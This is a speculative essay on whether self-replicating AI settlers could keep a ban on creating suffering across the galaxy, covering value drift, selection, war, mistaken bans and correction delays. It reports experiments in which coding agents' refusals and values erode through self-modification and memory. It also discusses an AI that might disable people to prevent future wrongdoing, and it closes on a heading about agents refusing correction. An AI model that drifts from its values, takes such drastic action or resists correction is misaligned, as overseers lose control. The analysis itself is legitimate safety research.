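*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a working system that restores its values in this way. An agent improves a program over 15 sessions, each starting from the previous session's code. Before every session, the surrounding software resets the agent's instructions, including a short statement of values and a set of safety rules. Over six tasks, with ten runs for each set of values, agents that valued openness to change scored better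 than agents with no stated values, and agents that valued caution and stability scored worse. The statements therefore continued to affect the agents' work as the code changed.

When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values, the performance gap between groups narrowed because the best groups got worse and the worst got better, so the agents were not simply discovering which values worked best. The experiment measured performance and programming style, not whether an agent would keep a moral rule that put it at a disadvantage. The reset also works because the agent has no control over the software that performs it. A settler could rewrite that software, so the reset would continue only if the settler chose to keep it.

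Even if a settler stores the ban exactly, its reading of the ban can drift, unless it relies on a stored interpreter that knows only what the makers knew. Isolated settlers can learn new facts about minds and work out consequences of the rules they brought, but the data processing inequality means they cannot recover a part of the makers' standard that nothing on board records or implies.

### From language models to settlers

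For settlers, the experiments matter most as evidence of how a rule can lose its influence while its text stays the same. In several of them, a record of past behaviour was enough to make the agent act differently, even though its instructions and parameters had not changed. A settler would have its own records, tools and procedures, which could change its behaviour in a similar way. Checking its ban and parameters for copying errors would miss such changes, so its makers would also need to test its behaviour with all its memories in place.

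We can learn much less from the size of the changes. A coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points after three rounds, but we can't assume they would keep falling at that rate. Results also varied widely between models and tasks. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted pressure that had affected older ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study by Shao and colleagues, was especially prone to misusing its memories. Progress in AI since those tests may have made some of these failures rarer and introduced others.

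The agents' goals also differed from the settlers'. Most agents had either a goal that a prompt had just given them or a habit of refusing harmful requests that training had rewarded, and neither is necessarily a final goal. The agents changed their memories, parameters or procedures, but the experiments did not have them predict how each change would affect their values and reject the bad changes. Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that does this, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute it. They do show that an AI system can be capable enough to improve itself without meeting the theorem's conditions.

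None of the experiments tested a ban on creating suffering. Refusing to write harmful code is a poor substitute, because a user has to ask for the code and the agent loses little by refusing. A settler would have to notice by itself that a new design might suffer, and then accept lower output to avoid building it.

Experiments of this length also couldn't show that the risk of losing the ban at each handover is below about 1 in 2,900, the level needed for even odds of keeping it through 2,000 handovers. If n independent handovers all succeed, the risk at each is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a risk below 1 in 2,900 would therefore take about 8,700 handovers without a loss. Sahoo and colleagues report 3,780 cycles of self-improvement, and even a perfect record over that many would only show that the risk was below about 1 in 1,260.

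## Competition between settlements

A population of settlers could lose its ban on suffering even if no settler wanted to drop it. Suppose one settler in a million lacks the ban because of an unnoticed fault, and gets more output from its star by torturing the minds that run its mines. If it uses the extra output to build more successors, its descendants will make up a growing share of all settlers, even though the others keep the ban.

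Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the example of early farmers, who were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers but got more food from the same land, so their larger populations tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. He also imagines digital minds that evolve to become better at their jobs. They might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of underperforming. Competition would favour whichever made them better workers, and the fear might amount to severe suffering.

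Whether this would happen to settlers depends mainly on how much the ban disadvantages them, how often settlers without it appear, and whether anyone can conquer a star that already has settlers.

### How fast violators would spread

Call settlers without the ban violators and settlers with it keepers. If violators grow at a rate r, and the ban costs keepers a fraction s of that rate, keepers grow at r(1 − s). The ratio of violators to keepers after a time t is then

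V/K = (V₀/K₀) × e^(rst),

where V₀/K₀ is the ratio at the start. If violators start at one in a million, they reach parity when e^(rst) equals a million, which takes a time of about 13.8/(rs).

If violators double in number every generation, r is about 0.69 per generation. With 500 years to a generation, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of the ban (s) | Generations to parity | Years to parity |
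|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 400 | 200,000 |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 5 million |
| One in a million | 20 million | 10 billion |

The violators' starting share matters much less than how much the ban slows growth. If violators started at one in a trillion instead of one in a million, they would need only twice as long to catch up.

But no population could keep doubling for 400 generations, because fewer than 40 doublings would give every star in the Milky Way a settler. If keeping the ban slowed growth by 5%, the violators' share would by then have risen only from one in a million to about four in a million. Selection could raise that share much further only if settlers kept competing for new stars long after their numbers stopped doubling. This could happen at the frontier if most of the successors that settlers launch never find a free star.

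### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled such a frontier to help explain why nobody has seen aliens. In his model, a wave of colonists lands at "oases" such as stars, builds up resources and launches "seeds" to colonise the next ones. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that each colony chooses its own strategy. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps the oasis. He also assumes that the wave has spread for long enough for selection to determine how colonists at its leading edge behave.

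The number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources it has built up by the time it launches, C is the cost of another seed and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At a stable leading edge, G equals 1. If it were higher, some colonists could launch a little earlier or fly a little farther, still maintain their numbers, and pull ahead of everyone else. The leading edge therefore moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, with huge growth at each star and huge losses between stars.

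Suppose a violator at the leading edge can launch 1,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives. A keeper with 5% fewer resources can launch only 950, so its G is 0.95. A line of keepers launching at the same pace as the violators would shrink to 0.6% of its original size after 100 hops. To maintain its numbers, it would have to build for longer before each launch, so it would fall behind.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. As long as colonists who fall behind the frontier retain their ancestors' preferences, they try to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations. So if selection at the frontier had favoured settlers without a ban, the ban would not return to a region just because the frontier had moved on.

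Hanson doesn't discuss suffering, and his model predicts the loss of a ban only if the ban slows settlers down. He also says his assumptions are not the only reasonable ones. In his later *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Without coordination, selection can determine which "personalities" prevail, as it does in biology.

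### The number of hops

A line of settlers that crossed the Milky Way in hops of ten light-years would need about 10,000 generations. If all settlers competed for the same stars, as the growth formula assumes, violators would become as numerous as compliant settlers before the line reached the far side whenever the ban reduced growth by more than about 0.2%. But violators compete only with their neighbours, so a simple geometrical model may be more realistic.

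Suppose violators build for 400 years at each star and keepers for 420, and both then travel for a century. The violators move 4% faster. If they start from one star on a straight frontier, they pull ahead and also spread sideways, reaching each star just before the keepers do. Once they have travelled a distance D, they hold a stretch of the frontier with a width of

2D × √(1 − (500/520)²) ≈ 0.55D.

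After 100,000 light-years, this stretch would be 55,000 light-years wide. The descendants of a single violator at one edge of the galaxy could therefore end up with about a third of the galaxy's disc. If the violator appeared only 1,000 light-years from the far side, the stretch would be just 550 light-years wide.

Longer hops would give selection far fewer generations to act. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short distances and many generations with an earlier model of long-range colonisation that has only a few. In Ellery's example of a population that triples 24 times, the growth rate r is about 1.1 per generation, and violators that started at one in a million would become as common as compliant settlers only if the ban reduced r by more than half.

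The makers might avoid a race between generations by sending every settler directly from home. The ban would then have to be passed on only once to reach each star. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the reachable galaxies beyond it. The makers' settlers would still have to arrive before any that others had launched without a ban.

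### Cheap values and patient settlers

Carl Shulman has argued that altruistic values need not slow expansion noticeably. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill star systems with happy people and another that wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both need probes that carry an AI system, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge. An instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to this data and slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, the altruists would then fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year.

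If the ban put settlers who kept it at that disadvantage, a line of violators that crossed the Milky Way would win a stretch of frontier about 0.3 light-years wide, which would usually contain no stars. Shulman points out that, because space is expanding, settlers can reach only the galaxies within a few billion light-years. Without that limit, even a tiny disadvantage would eventually matter.

Shulman's altruists can compete because they are patient. They expand at nearly full speed, burning resources as wastefully as their rivals where this helps, and start creating happy lives only when there is little left to claim. A ban on torture can't be postponed in this way, because it applies from the first star, while settlers are still racing. Their disadvantage therefore depends on how useful torture would be at that stage. If suffering has no use in a mature technology, the disadvantage may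 be close to Shulman's trillionth. But settlers might be able to make sure they avoid suffering only by building workers that feel nothing. If this reduced their growth rate by 1%, violators would need about 2,000 generations to reach parity, well under the 10,000 it takes to cross the galaxy in short hops.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption". Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever strategies their rivals use, so they have no inherent disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maximizing AI could act exactly as the AI does until it is time to use the resources each has gathered. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. An agent with moral constraints can't copy a strategy that violates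 them, and the most competitive strategy might involve a lot of suffering. Agents that don't care about value drift also keep the resources that others use to prevent it.

Skipping tests of whether successors have the ban could give violators an advantage even if torture were useless. Suppose a keeper spends one extra year in each 500-year generation on these tests. A violator that skipped them would spread only 0.2% faster, but after 100,000 light-years its descendants would hold a stretch of frontier more than 12,000 light-years wide. Precautions against losing the ban by accident can therefore make it harder for settlers to compete with those that have already lost it. A keeper could reduce the delay by running the tests while its factories were still growing.

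Unlike a ban, a goal of minimising suffering would let a settler torture during the race and use the stars it won to prevent greater suffering later. But the settlers that kept torturing longest would tend to win the most stars, so selection would favour stopping later and later until the free stars ran out. Carlsmith describes a similar pressure that favours agents that come to value growth or power for its own sake.

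Settlers who kept the ban would spread faster than violators if torturing meant losing trade worth more than five per cent of output.

### How often violators would appear

Selection can favour violators only once some exist. To reach 100 billion stars through 100 billion handovers with at most a 1% chance of producing even one violator, settlers must keep the risk at each handover to about one in ten trillion or less. Error correction could make copying faults rarer than that, but it would not stop settlers from misreading the ban or reasoning their way out of it.

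There is also an argument that replicators seldom stay immutable, even when they can be copied almost perfectly. A settlement contains many things that copy themselves, such as programs, designs and political factions. Each benefits if the others can change, because it can then influence them. As long as none dominates, the settlement as a whole will stay slightly changeable. This argument is speculative and may not apply where one system controls all copying. If it is right, some settlers might choose to leave room for change, and better memory chips then wouldn't stop new violators from appearing.

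Violators could also come from elsewhere. Other people on Earth might launch settlers that never had a ban, or an alien civilisation might already be expanding. Carlsmith accepts that a civilisation that limited its own competitiveness would probably lose to aliens that did not, although he guesses that no aliens are close enough to matter.

### Suppressing violators

Keepers could try to stop the first few violators before they became common. In the online discussion of JordanStone's essay, a commenter named Buck suggests AI monitors much like Forethought's nightwatchmen, and Toby Ord suggests binding all settlements to a common constitution. It would rule out hostile acts, the advanced weapons that would enable them, and improper attempts to seize new territory. If settlers obeyed it, Hanson's assumption that empty stars go to whoever lands first would no longer hold, and a faster line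 would gain little from its speed.

Whether keepers could catch a line that broke the rules depends on how fast the frontier moves. If each hop covers ten light-years and each generation takes 500 years, the frontier advances two light-years per century. A radio warning sent from 1,000 light-years behind would reach the frontier in about 1,020 years, so keepers farther along it could prepare. Ships flying nonstop at a tenth of the speed of light would need 12,500 years. If the frontier moved at nearly the speed of light, a warning would catch up very slowly, and ships might never catch up.

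Policing also uses resources, so keepers that left it to others would spread faster than keepers that did their share. Selection could therefore weaken the willingness to police before it weakened the ban itself. A constitution would have to require policing as well as good behaviour, perhaps by barring settlers from launching successors until they had contributed to policing.

Carlsmith distinguishes rivals that dislike racing to expand from "locust-like" rivals, which value only rapid expansion. Coordination can help with the first kind. A settlement that breaks the ban only because torture raises its output by five per cent might stop if its neighbours offered it six per cent more. Locust-like agents would refuse any agreement to slow down. The classic solution is to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful, which Carlsmith finds frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus,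 who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Attempting it would require great foresight and could produce totalitarian control or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this prevention, at least against locust-like values.

Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least the probability that they are all missing. For example, if there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that coordination would then fail too, and a 40% chance that defenders would then have no strong advantage, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 10%.

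### Can anyone take a settled star?

If defence is much easier than attack, the race for territory ends once every star has been claimed. Forethought argues that settlers could then keep their original star systems indefinitely, apart from any they traded or gave away. A settlement that kept the ban and produced 5% less than its neighbour would be as safe as any other.

JordanStone assumes that at the limits of technology, destructive power will defeat every defence. He compares the thousands of years it took to build countries with the hour in which nuclear weapons could destroy any of them. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) also argues that war in space favours surprise attacks, because they could come from any direction and fortifications would not stop them. The victim might be unable to strike back or even identify the attacker.

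In a reply to JordanStone, Lukas Finnveden puts the chance that attack has the advantage below 50%. To destroy something very distant, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and the defender can move the target unpredictably. This seems to work well even between neighbouring stars. If the stars are ten light-years apart, an attacker with a laser sees the target as it was ten years earlier, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 20 years would be about 630,000 kilometres from its expected position, farther than the Moon is from Earth. But planets cannot dodge like this, and a guided projectile could correct its course on the way.

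The essayist Beren Millidge has made a longer case for defence. He imagines defenders living in billions of small habitats on random orbits and using lasers to push incoming projectiles off course. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a review of the physics in his essay, calculates that the lasers would have about 4,000 seconds to deflect a projectile crossing the last light-hour at 90% of the speed of light. The review finds mistakes in several of Millidge's steps. For instance, he suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but its gravity would focus light instead of blocking it. His main conclusion may still hold, according to the review.

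Aviel Parrack points out in the discussion of JordanStone's essay that a strong defence would make violators of the ban unassailable too. Other settlers might regard torture as a just cause for war and still be unable to stop it. Whether the ban held in a given place would then depend on whether keepers or violators arrived there first.

If attack is easier than defense, keepers could stop the torture, but violators could also conquer keepers. The result might depend on which side was more numerous when the fighting started. If only one settler in a million were a violator, a coalition of keepers could overwhelm the violators even if each violator were slightly more productive. Once violators equaled keepers in number, their extra output could decide the war. Early action therefore matters most when settlers can conquer one another, although a weapon that destroyed whole regions could make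 numbers irrelevant.

### Predatory probes

Settlers might also evolve to live off other settlers. A predator could save itself the work of mining by attacking finished factories and using their parts to build more predators. JordanStone lists predator–prey dynamics among the ways a galactic civilisation might collapse. The standard model in ecology, the Lotka–Volterra equations, describes the basic process. If x is the number of ordinary settlers and y the number of predators, then

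dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − dy.

The number of settlers grows at rate a when they are left alone, b measures how quickly predators destroy them, c measures how many new predators result, and d is the rate at which predators die or break down. More settlers lead to more predators, which reduce the number of settlers until the predators run short of victims and the cycle begins again.

Predators that attacked all settlers equally would not change the competition between keepers and violators, because both growth rates would fall by the same amount. Suppose instead that predators destroyed 10% of keepers in each generation but only 5% of violators, perhaps because violators used their extra output to build weapons. If the ban lowered keepers' growth rate by 5%, violators would catch up with them after about 160 generations instead of 400. If keepers defended one another so well that they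 lost only 5% and violators lost 10%, keepers would grow faster despite the ban.

Predators can live this way only if they can take settled stars. Finnveden doubts that hostile self-replicating machines would destroy an advanced civilisation, because the civilisation could probably detect and destroy their weapons before they became dangerous enough to do so. Strong defences would leave predators with too few victims to survive, whether or not their values changed.

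### Competition inside a star system

Selection would continue within each settlement even if its borders were secure. Carlsmith notes that selection takes place at many levels and asks whether a society would have to shut all of it down. A single star could power vast numbers of software minds, which might copy themselves far more often than settlers launch ships. Suppose that minds without the ban could double in number every day, that the ban reduced the growth rate of the rest by 0.1%, and that all of them competed freely for computing power. Violators that started as one in a million minds would make up half the population in about 55 years.

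A settlement could prevent this by deciding which programs may copy themselves, and by allocating computing power on some basis other than how fast a program grows. Such control would be much easier within one star system than across a galaxy, because signals can cross a star system in hours or days. But whatever controlled the copying would itself have to keep the ban.

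## The cost of faithfully keeping a mistaken ban

Suppose settlers copy the ban exactly, judge their successors correctly and stop violators from spreading. The ban will then mean the same thing at the thousandth star as it did at launch. If its makers got something wrong, every settler will repeat the mistake, and these safeguards will make it hard to correct.

The ban might leave out some minds that suffer, or forbid lives that would be harmless or even good. Settlers might do great harm by enforcing it. In the worst case, a small error might reverse it, so that settlers create the suffering it was meant to prevent.

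### Too narrow, too broad or too harsh

If the makers wrongly left mining controllers out of the ban, settlers could torture billions of them while obeying it. The ban might even increase the number of victims, because a settler forbidden to run a thousand humanlike workers in pain may replace them with a million controllers. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI systems that faithfully followed today's values could lock in our moral blind spots. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that aligning AI with human intentions seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent astronomical suffering.

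A ban on creating any mind that might ever suffer severely would have the opposite fault. If one humanlike life in a hundred includes severe suffering, a settler that creates a million people can expect 10,000 such cases, so under this ban it would create nobody. In *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Chomanski (2021) finds that each of three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious, applied consistently, also implies that having children is at best morally problematic. People who see no loss in an empty galaxy would be unlikely to call the ban a mistake, but for anyone who values future lives, it could eliminate nearly all of the future's value.

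Even a ban with the right limits can do harm if settlers enforce it badly. Suppose that a thousand of a billion settlements practise torture, and that a remote test detects all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent settlements. A coalition that destroyed every flagged settlement would destroy about a million innocent ones, or about a thousand for each guilty one, along with the victims it meant to help. An essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik's website, gives a smaller example from Earth. Some Buddhist organisations ordered birds in bulk to set them free, and hunters waited nearby to recapture them.

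### From avoiding harm to preventing births

In his paper on deontology and AI safety, D'Alessandro describes how a rule against harm could be both too broad and dangerous to enforce. He distinguishes moral alignment, meaning that plausible moral rules largely guide an AI's behaviour, from safety, meaning that it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An AI could have either without the other. He focuses on deontology because it is popular with ethicists and its rules against harm make it look safe.

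Many deontologists accept a harm-benefit asymmetry, which says that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. It explains why killing one person to save another is wrong, although killing one to save a million might not be. D'Alessandro shows how it can lead to anti-natalism, the view that creating new people is wrong:

1. Creating a person causes the pains and pleasures of that person's life.
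2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a typical life are not that much greater than its harms.
5. Creating a person is therefore wrong.

The argument doesn't require most lives to be bad. If a harm counts ten times as much as an equal benefit, it would be wrong to create someone whose life contained five times as much pleasure as pain.

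An AI that accepted this conclusion might only refuse to help create anyone. On the usual view, deontological rules govern an agent's own acts, so the AI could not kill people to stop them from having children. D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI might still be dangerous. First, if it expected people to use it, or a later version of it, to fill the galaxies with new minds, it might act now to prevent its own future wrongdoing. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller violation to avoid committing larger ones later. By that standard, painlessly disabling ten billion people would be better than helping to create 10²³ others. Second, the AI might want everyone else to obey the rule too, and persuade a few leaders that humanity should stop reproducing.

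The first danger is greater for settlers than for most AI systems. A creation ban lasts only if each settler takes responsibility for what its successors build. If the ban were also anti-natalist, this responsibility would give settlers a reason to end colonisation by force.

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) gives a strong reply to *The Paralysis Argument*, which claims that constraints on harm imply that we should do almost nothing. She argues that if an act raises nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. A trip to the shop may change who is born centuries later, but it doesn't make any particular person more likely to suffer. D'Alessandro accepts this reply.

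Extending the reply to procreation would weaken the case for a suffering prohibition. The extension would hold that parents do not raise their child's risk, because someone who does not yet exist has no prior risk to raise. The same is true of a mind that a settler creates in order to torture it. A better response may be to judge each life as a whole. Deontologists often accept strong reasons against creating people with bad lives. A ban based on those reasons could forbid creating a life of torture but allow one whose pleasures far exceed its pains, without treating each pain as a separate offence.

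Deontologists can also object that disabling or sterilising people without their consent is a grave violation. An AI that was forbidden to do this would be dangerous only if it could break the rule to prevent its own later violations, or if it ranked such acts as minor. If the objection is right, the catastrophe is less likely, but this doesn't refute D'Alessandro, who claims only that deontological AI need not be safe. In an online exchange about the argument, D'Alessandro stresses that an agent's behaviour depends on how it defines the concepts in its rules and weighs different violations, as well as on how the rules are worded.

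The obvious repairs also have problems. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, the life with five times as much pleasure as pain would be permissible, but D'Alessandro notes that weakening the asymmetry brings the theory closer to consequentialism. Designers could instead train an AI to defer to human authorities. In the fine-tuning experiments in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) find that this reduces existential risk but makes it easier for a user to induce other unsafe behaviour.

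### Reversed goals

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses "suffering risks" to mean outcomes that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale. One possible cause is a near miss, an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds. The Reducing Suffering essay illustrates this with a case called SignFlip, in which designers write a function V that scores every outcome by human values and tell an AI to maximise it. An error changes V to −V, so the AI looks for the worst possible outcome.

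Error-correcting memory can repair a sign flipped by a cosmic ray, but not one that a designer wrote incorrectly. People do make such mistakes. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a member of Hillary Clinton's staff meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The typo did more damage than a meaningless reply would have, because it helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

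In a milder case from the same essay, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but gets their design slightly wrong, so the minds suffer from depression or anxiety. This suffering would be far less intense than under SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause it.

The essay also gives a simple calculation of when it is worth telling an AI to oppose suffering at all. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create, and suppose that without such an instruction the future would contain a millionth of M. A successful instruction can then prevent at most M/1,000,000, whereas a reversed one causes M. If p is the probability of reversal, the instruction reduces expected suffering only if

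p × M < M/1,000,000,

or p is below one in a million. The essay calls the calculation simplistic and reaches no overall verdict. The threshold depends entirely on the assumed starting point. If settlers without a ban would create 1% of the possible suffering, a ban would be worthwhile at any probability of reversal below 1%.

A ban may also be less dangerous than a goal if it is reversed. A settler whose goal of minimising suffering was reversed would try to cause as much suffering as possible. If a ban on torture became a requirement to torture, a settler that mainly wanted output would have to torture someone, but would have no reason to maximise suffering.

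Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* recommends keeping an AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than death. One proposal is to add a decoy to the AI's values, such as a rule that the worst possible event is a certain meaningless number appearing on paper. If an error flipped the sign of the AI's values, making it seek what it was meant to avoid, it would fill the universe with harmless paper. But an AI with the correct sign would see that the rule created the danger of the event it describes and would have a reason to leave the rule out of its successor, so goal preservation would not protect the decoy.

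Arbital suggests that an early AI should store no description of outcomes worse than death. It could avoid every major effect its operators had not approved, and label both death and torture "bad". A reader objects that such an AI would be indifferent if it had to cause one or the other. A ban on suffering also has to identify suffering somehow. Settlers could instead carry a list of approved mind designs. The list would contain no instructions for torture even if someone reversed it, but it would forbid many harmless minds its makers had never considered.

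It is uncertain whether near misses are worse than complete failures. The Reducing Suffering essay points out that an AI with roughly human values might still avoid the worst agony, while one that cared only about paperclips would simulate agony whenever that was useful.

### How late a correction arrives

Suppose people at home discover a mistake T years after launch and send a correction at the speed of light, c. If the settlers' frontier has moved outward at a steady speed v, it is already a distance vT away. The signal gains on it at a rate of c − v, so it catches up after a further

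t = vT/(c − v).

| Speed of the frontier | Further wait if T = 100 years | Further wait if T = 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02c | 2 years | 204 years |
| 0.5c | 100 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.9c | 900 years | 90,000 years |
| 0.99c | 9,900 years | 990,000 years |

At 0.9c, a mistake that took a century to find would spread 900 light-years, past millions of stars, before the correction reached the frontier. The wait is longer if the first report of the mistake has to come from the settlers. A settler reaches a star 100 light-years away after 111 years. If it finds a fault there and reports it immediately, the report reaches home 211 years after launch, and a correction sent at once needs another 1,900 years to reach the frontier. The settler could warn its neighbours sooner, but only if it recognised the fault and knew how to repair it.

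The harm done before a correction arrives depends on the kind of mistake. If the ban was too broad, settlers can start creating good lives after the correction, and may have lost only time. If it was too narrow, or settlers enforced it by destroying innocent settlements, the correction comes too late for the victims. This difference is a reason for makers who are unsure whether a kind of mind suffers to protect it at first and relax the rule later.

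### The cosmic horizon

Corrections sent to distant galaxies may never arrive, because the space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light-years in today's distances. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe. Each year the horizon shrinks by about one light-year, and roughly three more galaxies move beyond it.

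Ord shows that travellers who maintain a constant fraction of the speed of light can reach the same fraction of the distance light could reach. At 0.99c, settlers could get about 16.3 billion light-years from home. A correction sent within about 165 million years of launch would therefore reach them all, though some would wait billions of years for it. At 0.9999c, the correction would have to be sent within about 1.65 million years.

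Two-way contact has a much shorter range. Even at the speed of light, a traveller can go at most half the horizon distance, or 8.2 billion light-years, and still return or send a signal back. If a settler has to reach a galaxy, report a fault and receive an answer, three journeys must fit within the horizon distance, so the galaxy can be at most 5.5 billion light-years away. Only about 4% of the reachable galaxies are that close. In around 150 billion years, even neighbouring groups of galaxies will lose contact with one another, and anyone here will then be able to affect only our own group.

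These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, reports that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, fit a constant density on their own but suggest dark energy may be weakening when combined with other measurements. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists the strength of this evidence as 3.1 to 3.3 standard deviations after a recalibration of the supernova data, below the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) attributes the signal to an older disagreement between measurements and finds the new evidence consistent with a constant density.

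*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a model in which the universe may eventually stop expanding and collapse. Given the paper's data and prior assumptions, the probability of collapse is 93.8%, although the best-fitting version of the model does not collapse. If dark energy faded so much that expansion stopped accelerating for good, the horizon would disappear and every correction would eventually arrive. A collapsing universe could still have a horizon because light would have only a finite time to travel, according to *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*. The first dark-energy results from the full five-year survey are expected in 2027, according to SOMMa's *DESI Completes Planned 3D Map of the Universe and Continues Exploring*. Regardless of those results, a correction sent a century after departure would still take 900 years to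 reach settlers moving at 0.9c.

### Whether to wait before launch

The makers could avoid some of these delays by examining the ban for longer before anyone leaves. Ord sees little reason to hurry, because waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. He calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what settlers achieve in each galaxy by one part in five billion. A century of examination before launch would put about one in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of range. If the makers instead found the mistake a century after launch, settlers moving at 0.99c would carry it for another 9,900 years before a correction reached them.

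If the makers delay launch to study the ban, the risk of disaster at home may matter much more than the lost galaxies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ban contains a mistake that would make the whole expansion worthless, and that each century of study halves this chance. If the makers count only lost galaxies, they should wait about 23 centuries. But if civilisation also has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself before launch, they should wait only four. They should wait longer if expanding under a mistaken ban would be worse than not expanding.

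JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. A commenter on his essay doubts that waiting is wise once fast probes exist, because settlers spreading in all directions might put some of civilisation beyond the reach of any disaster. Another participant points out that two probes leaving home in opposite directions at 0.7c each see the other recede at only 0.94c, so a disaster spreading at the speed of light could still catch them. Settlements would be a better defence against slower disasters, such as a war on Earth.

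Rivals are a more serious obstacle to waiting. If careful makers wait a century while others launch settlers without a ban, the careful makers' settlers will reach every star a century late unless they travel faster. A delay therefore needs wide agreement, perhaps long before anyone can reach another star. JordanStone recalls Daniel Deudney's argument that a self-sustaining colony on Mars would already be a point of no return, because its culture would diverge and Earth could not control it.

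Delaying the launch will not reveal every mistake. Tests at home could find a reversed sign or a disastrous method of enforcement more easily than a gap in the ban's coverage. The makers might therefore launch before they are sure of the ban but limit the settlers' speed at first. If the settlers travel at half the speed of light, a correction sent at light speed takes as long to reach them as the mistake took to find. After a thousand years at that speed, they would be 490 light-years behind settlers moving at 0.99c, which would matter little unless rivals were racing them. But a correction that arrived in time would still be useless if the settlers refused to accept it.

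## Designs that protect values and still allow correction

The makers could seal the ban before launch, so that neither the settler nor anyone else could alter it. No forged message or clever argument could then remove the ban, but nobody could repair it either. If the makers leave a way to amend the ban, it may allow bad changes as well as good ones. A thief could steal the makers' codes, people at home could come to tolerate torture, or a settler could amend the ban to get more output.

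### When an amendable ban is better

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that the ban is wrong at launch, g the chance that amendment repairs a wrong ban, and h the chance that amendment spoils a sound one. Suppose that a wrong ban does equal harm whether the makers wrote it that way or someone spoiled it later. An amendable ban is then better than a sealed one if

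p × g > (1 − p) × h.

Suppose g = 0.5 and h = 0.1. If p is 0.2, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.08, so the makers should allow amendments. If p is 0.1, the two sides are 0.05 and 0.09, so they should seal the ban. The break-even value of p is h/(g + h), or about 17%. Checking the ban more carefully before launch weakens the case for letting anyone change it afterwards.

The assumption of equal harm matters a great deal. Suppose the original mistake leaves out one kind of mining controller, while a bad amendment would remove the whole ban and do ten times as much harm. If p is 0.2 and g is 0.5, allowing amendments is worthwhile only if h is below 1.25%.

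The model also allows for only one amendment, although settlers could amend the ban in every generation. Suppose the ban has a 10% chance of being wrong at launch, and each generation has a 5% chance of repairing a wrong ban and a 0.1% chance of spoiling a sound one. Suppose also that nobody repairs a ban that an amendment has spoiled.

| When amendments stop | Chance that the ban is then sound |
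|---|---|
| At launch | 90% |
| After 33 generations | 95% |
| After 2,000 generations | 14% |

With these numbers, the best plan is to allow amendments for about 33 generations, or 16,500 years, and then seal the ban. But settlers might first meet a new kind of mind in year 20,000, when it would be too late to extend the ban to cover it. The model also leaves out the harm that a wrong ban does before anyone repairs it, which grows with signal delay. And g will be close to zero if settlers refuse amendments.

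### Why an agent might refuse correction

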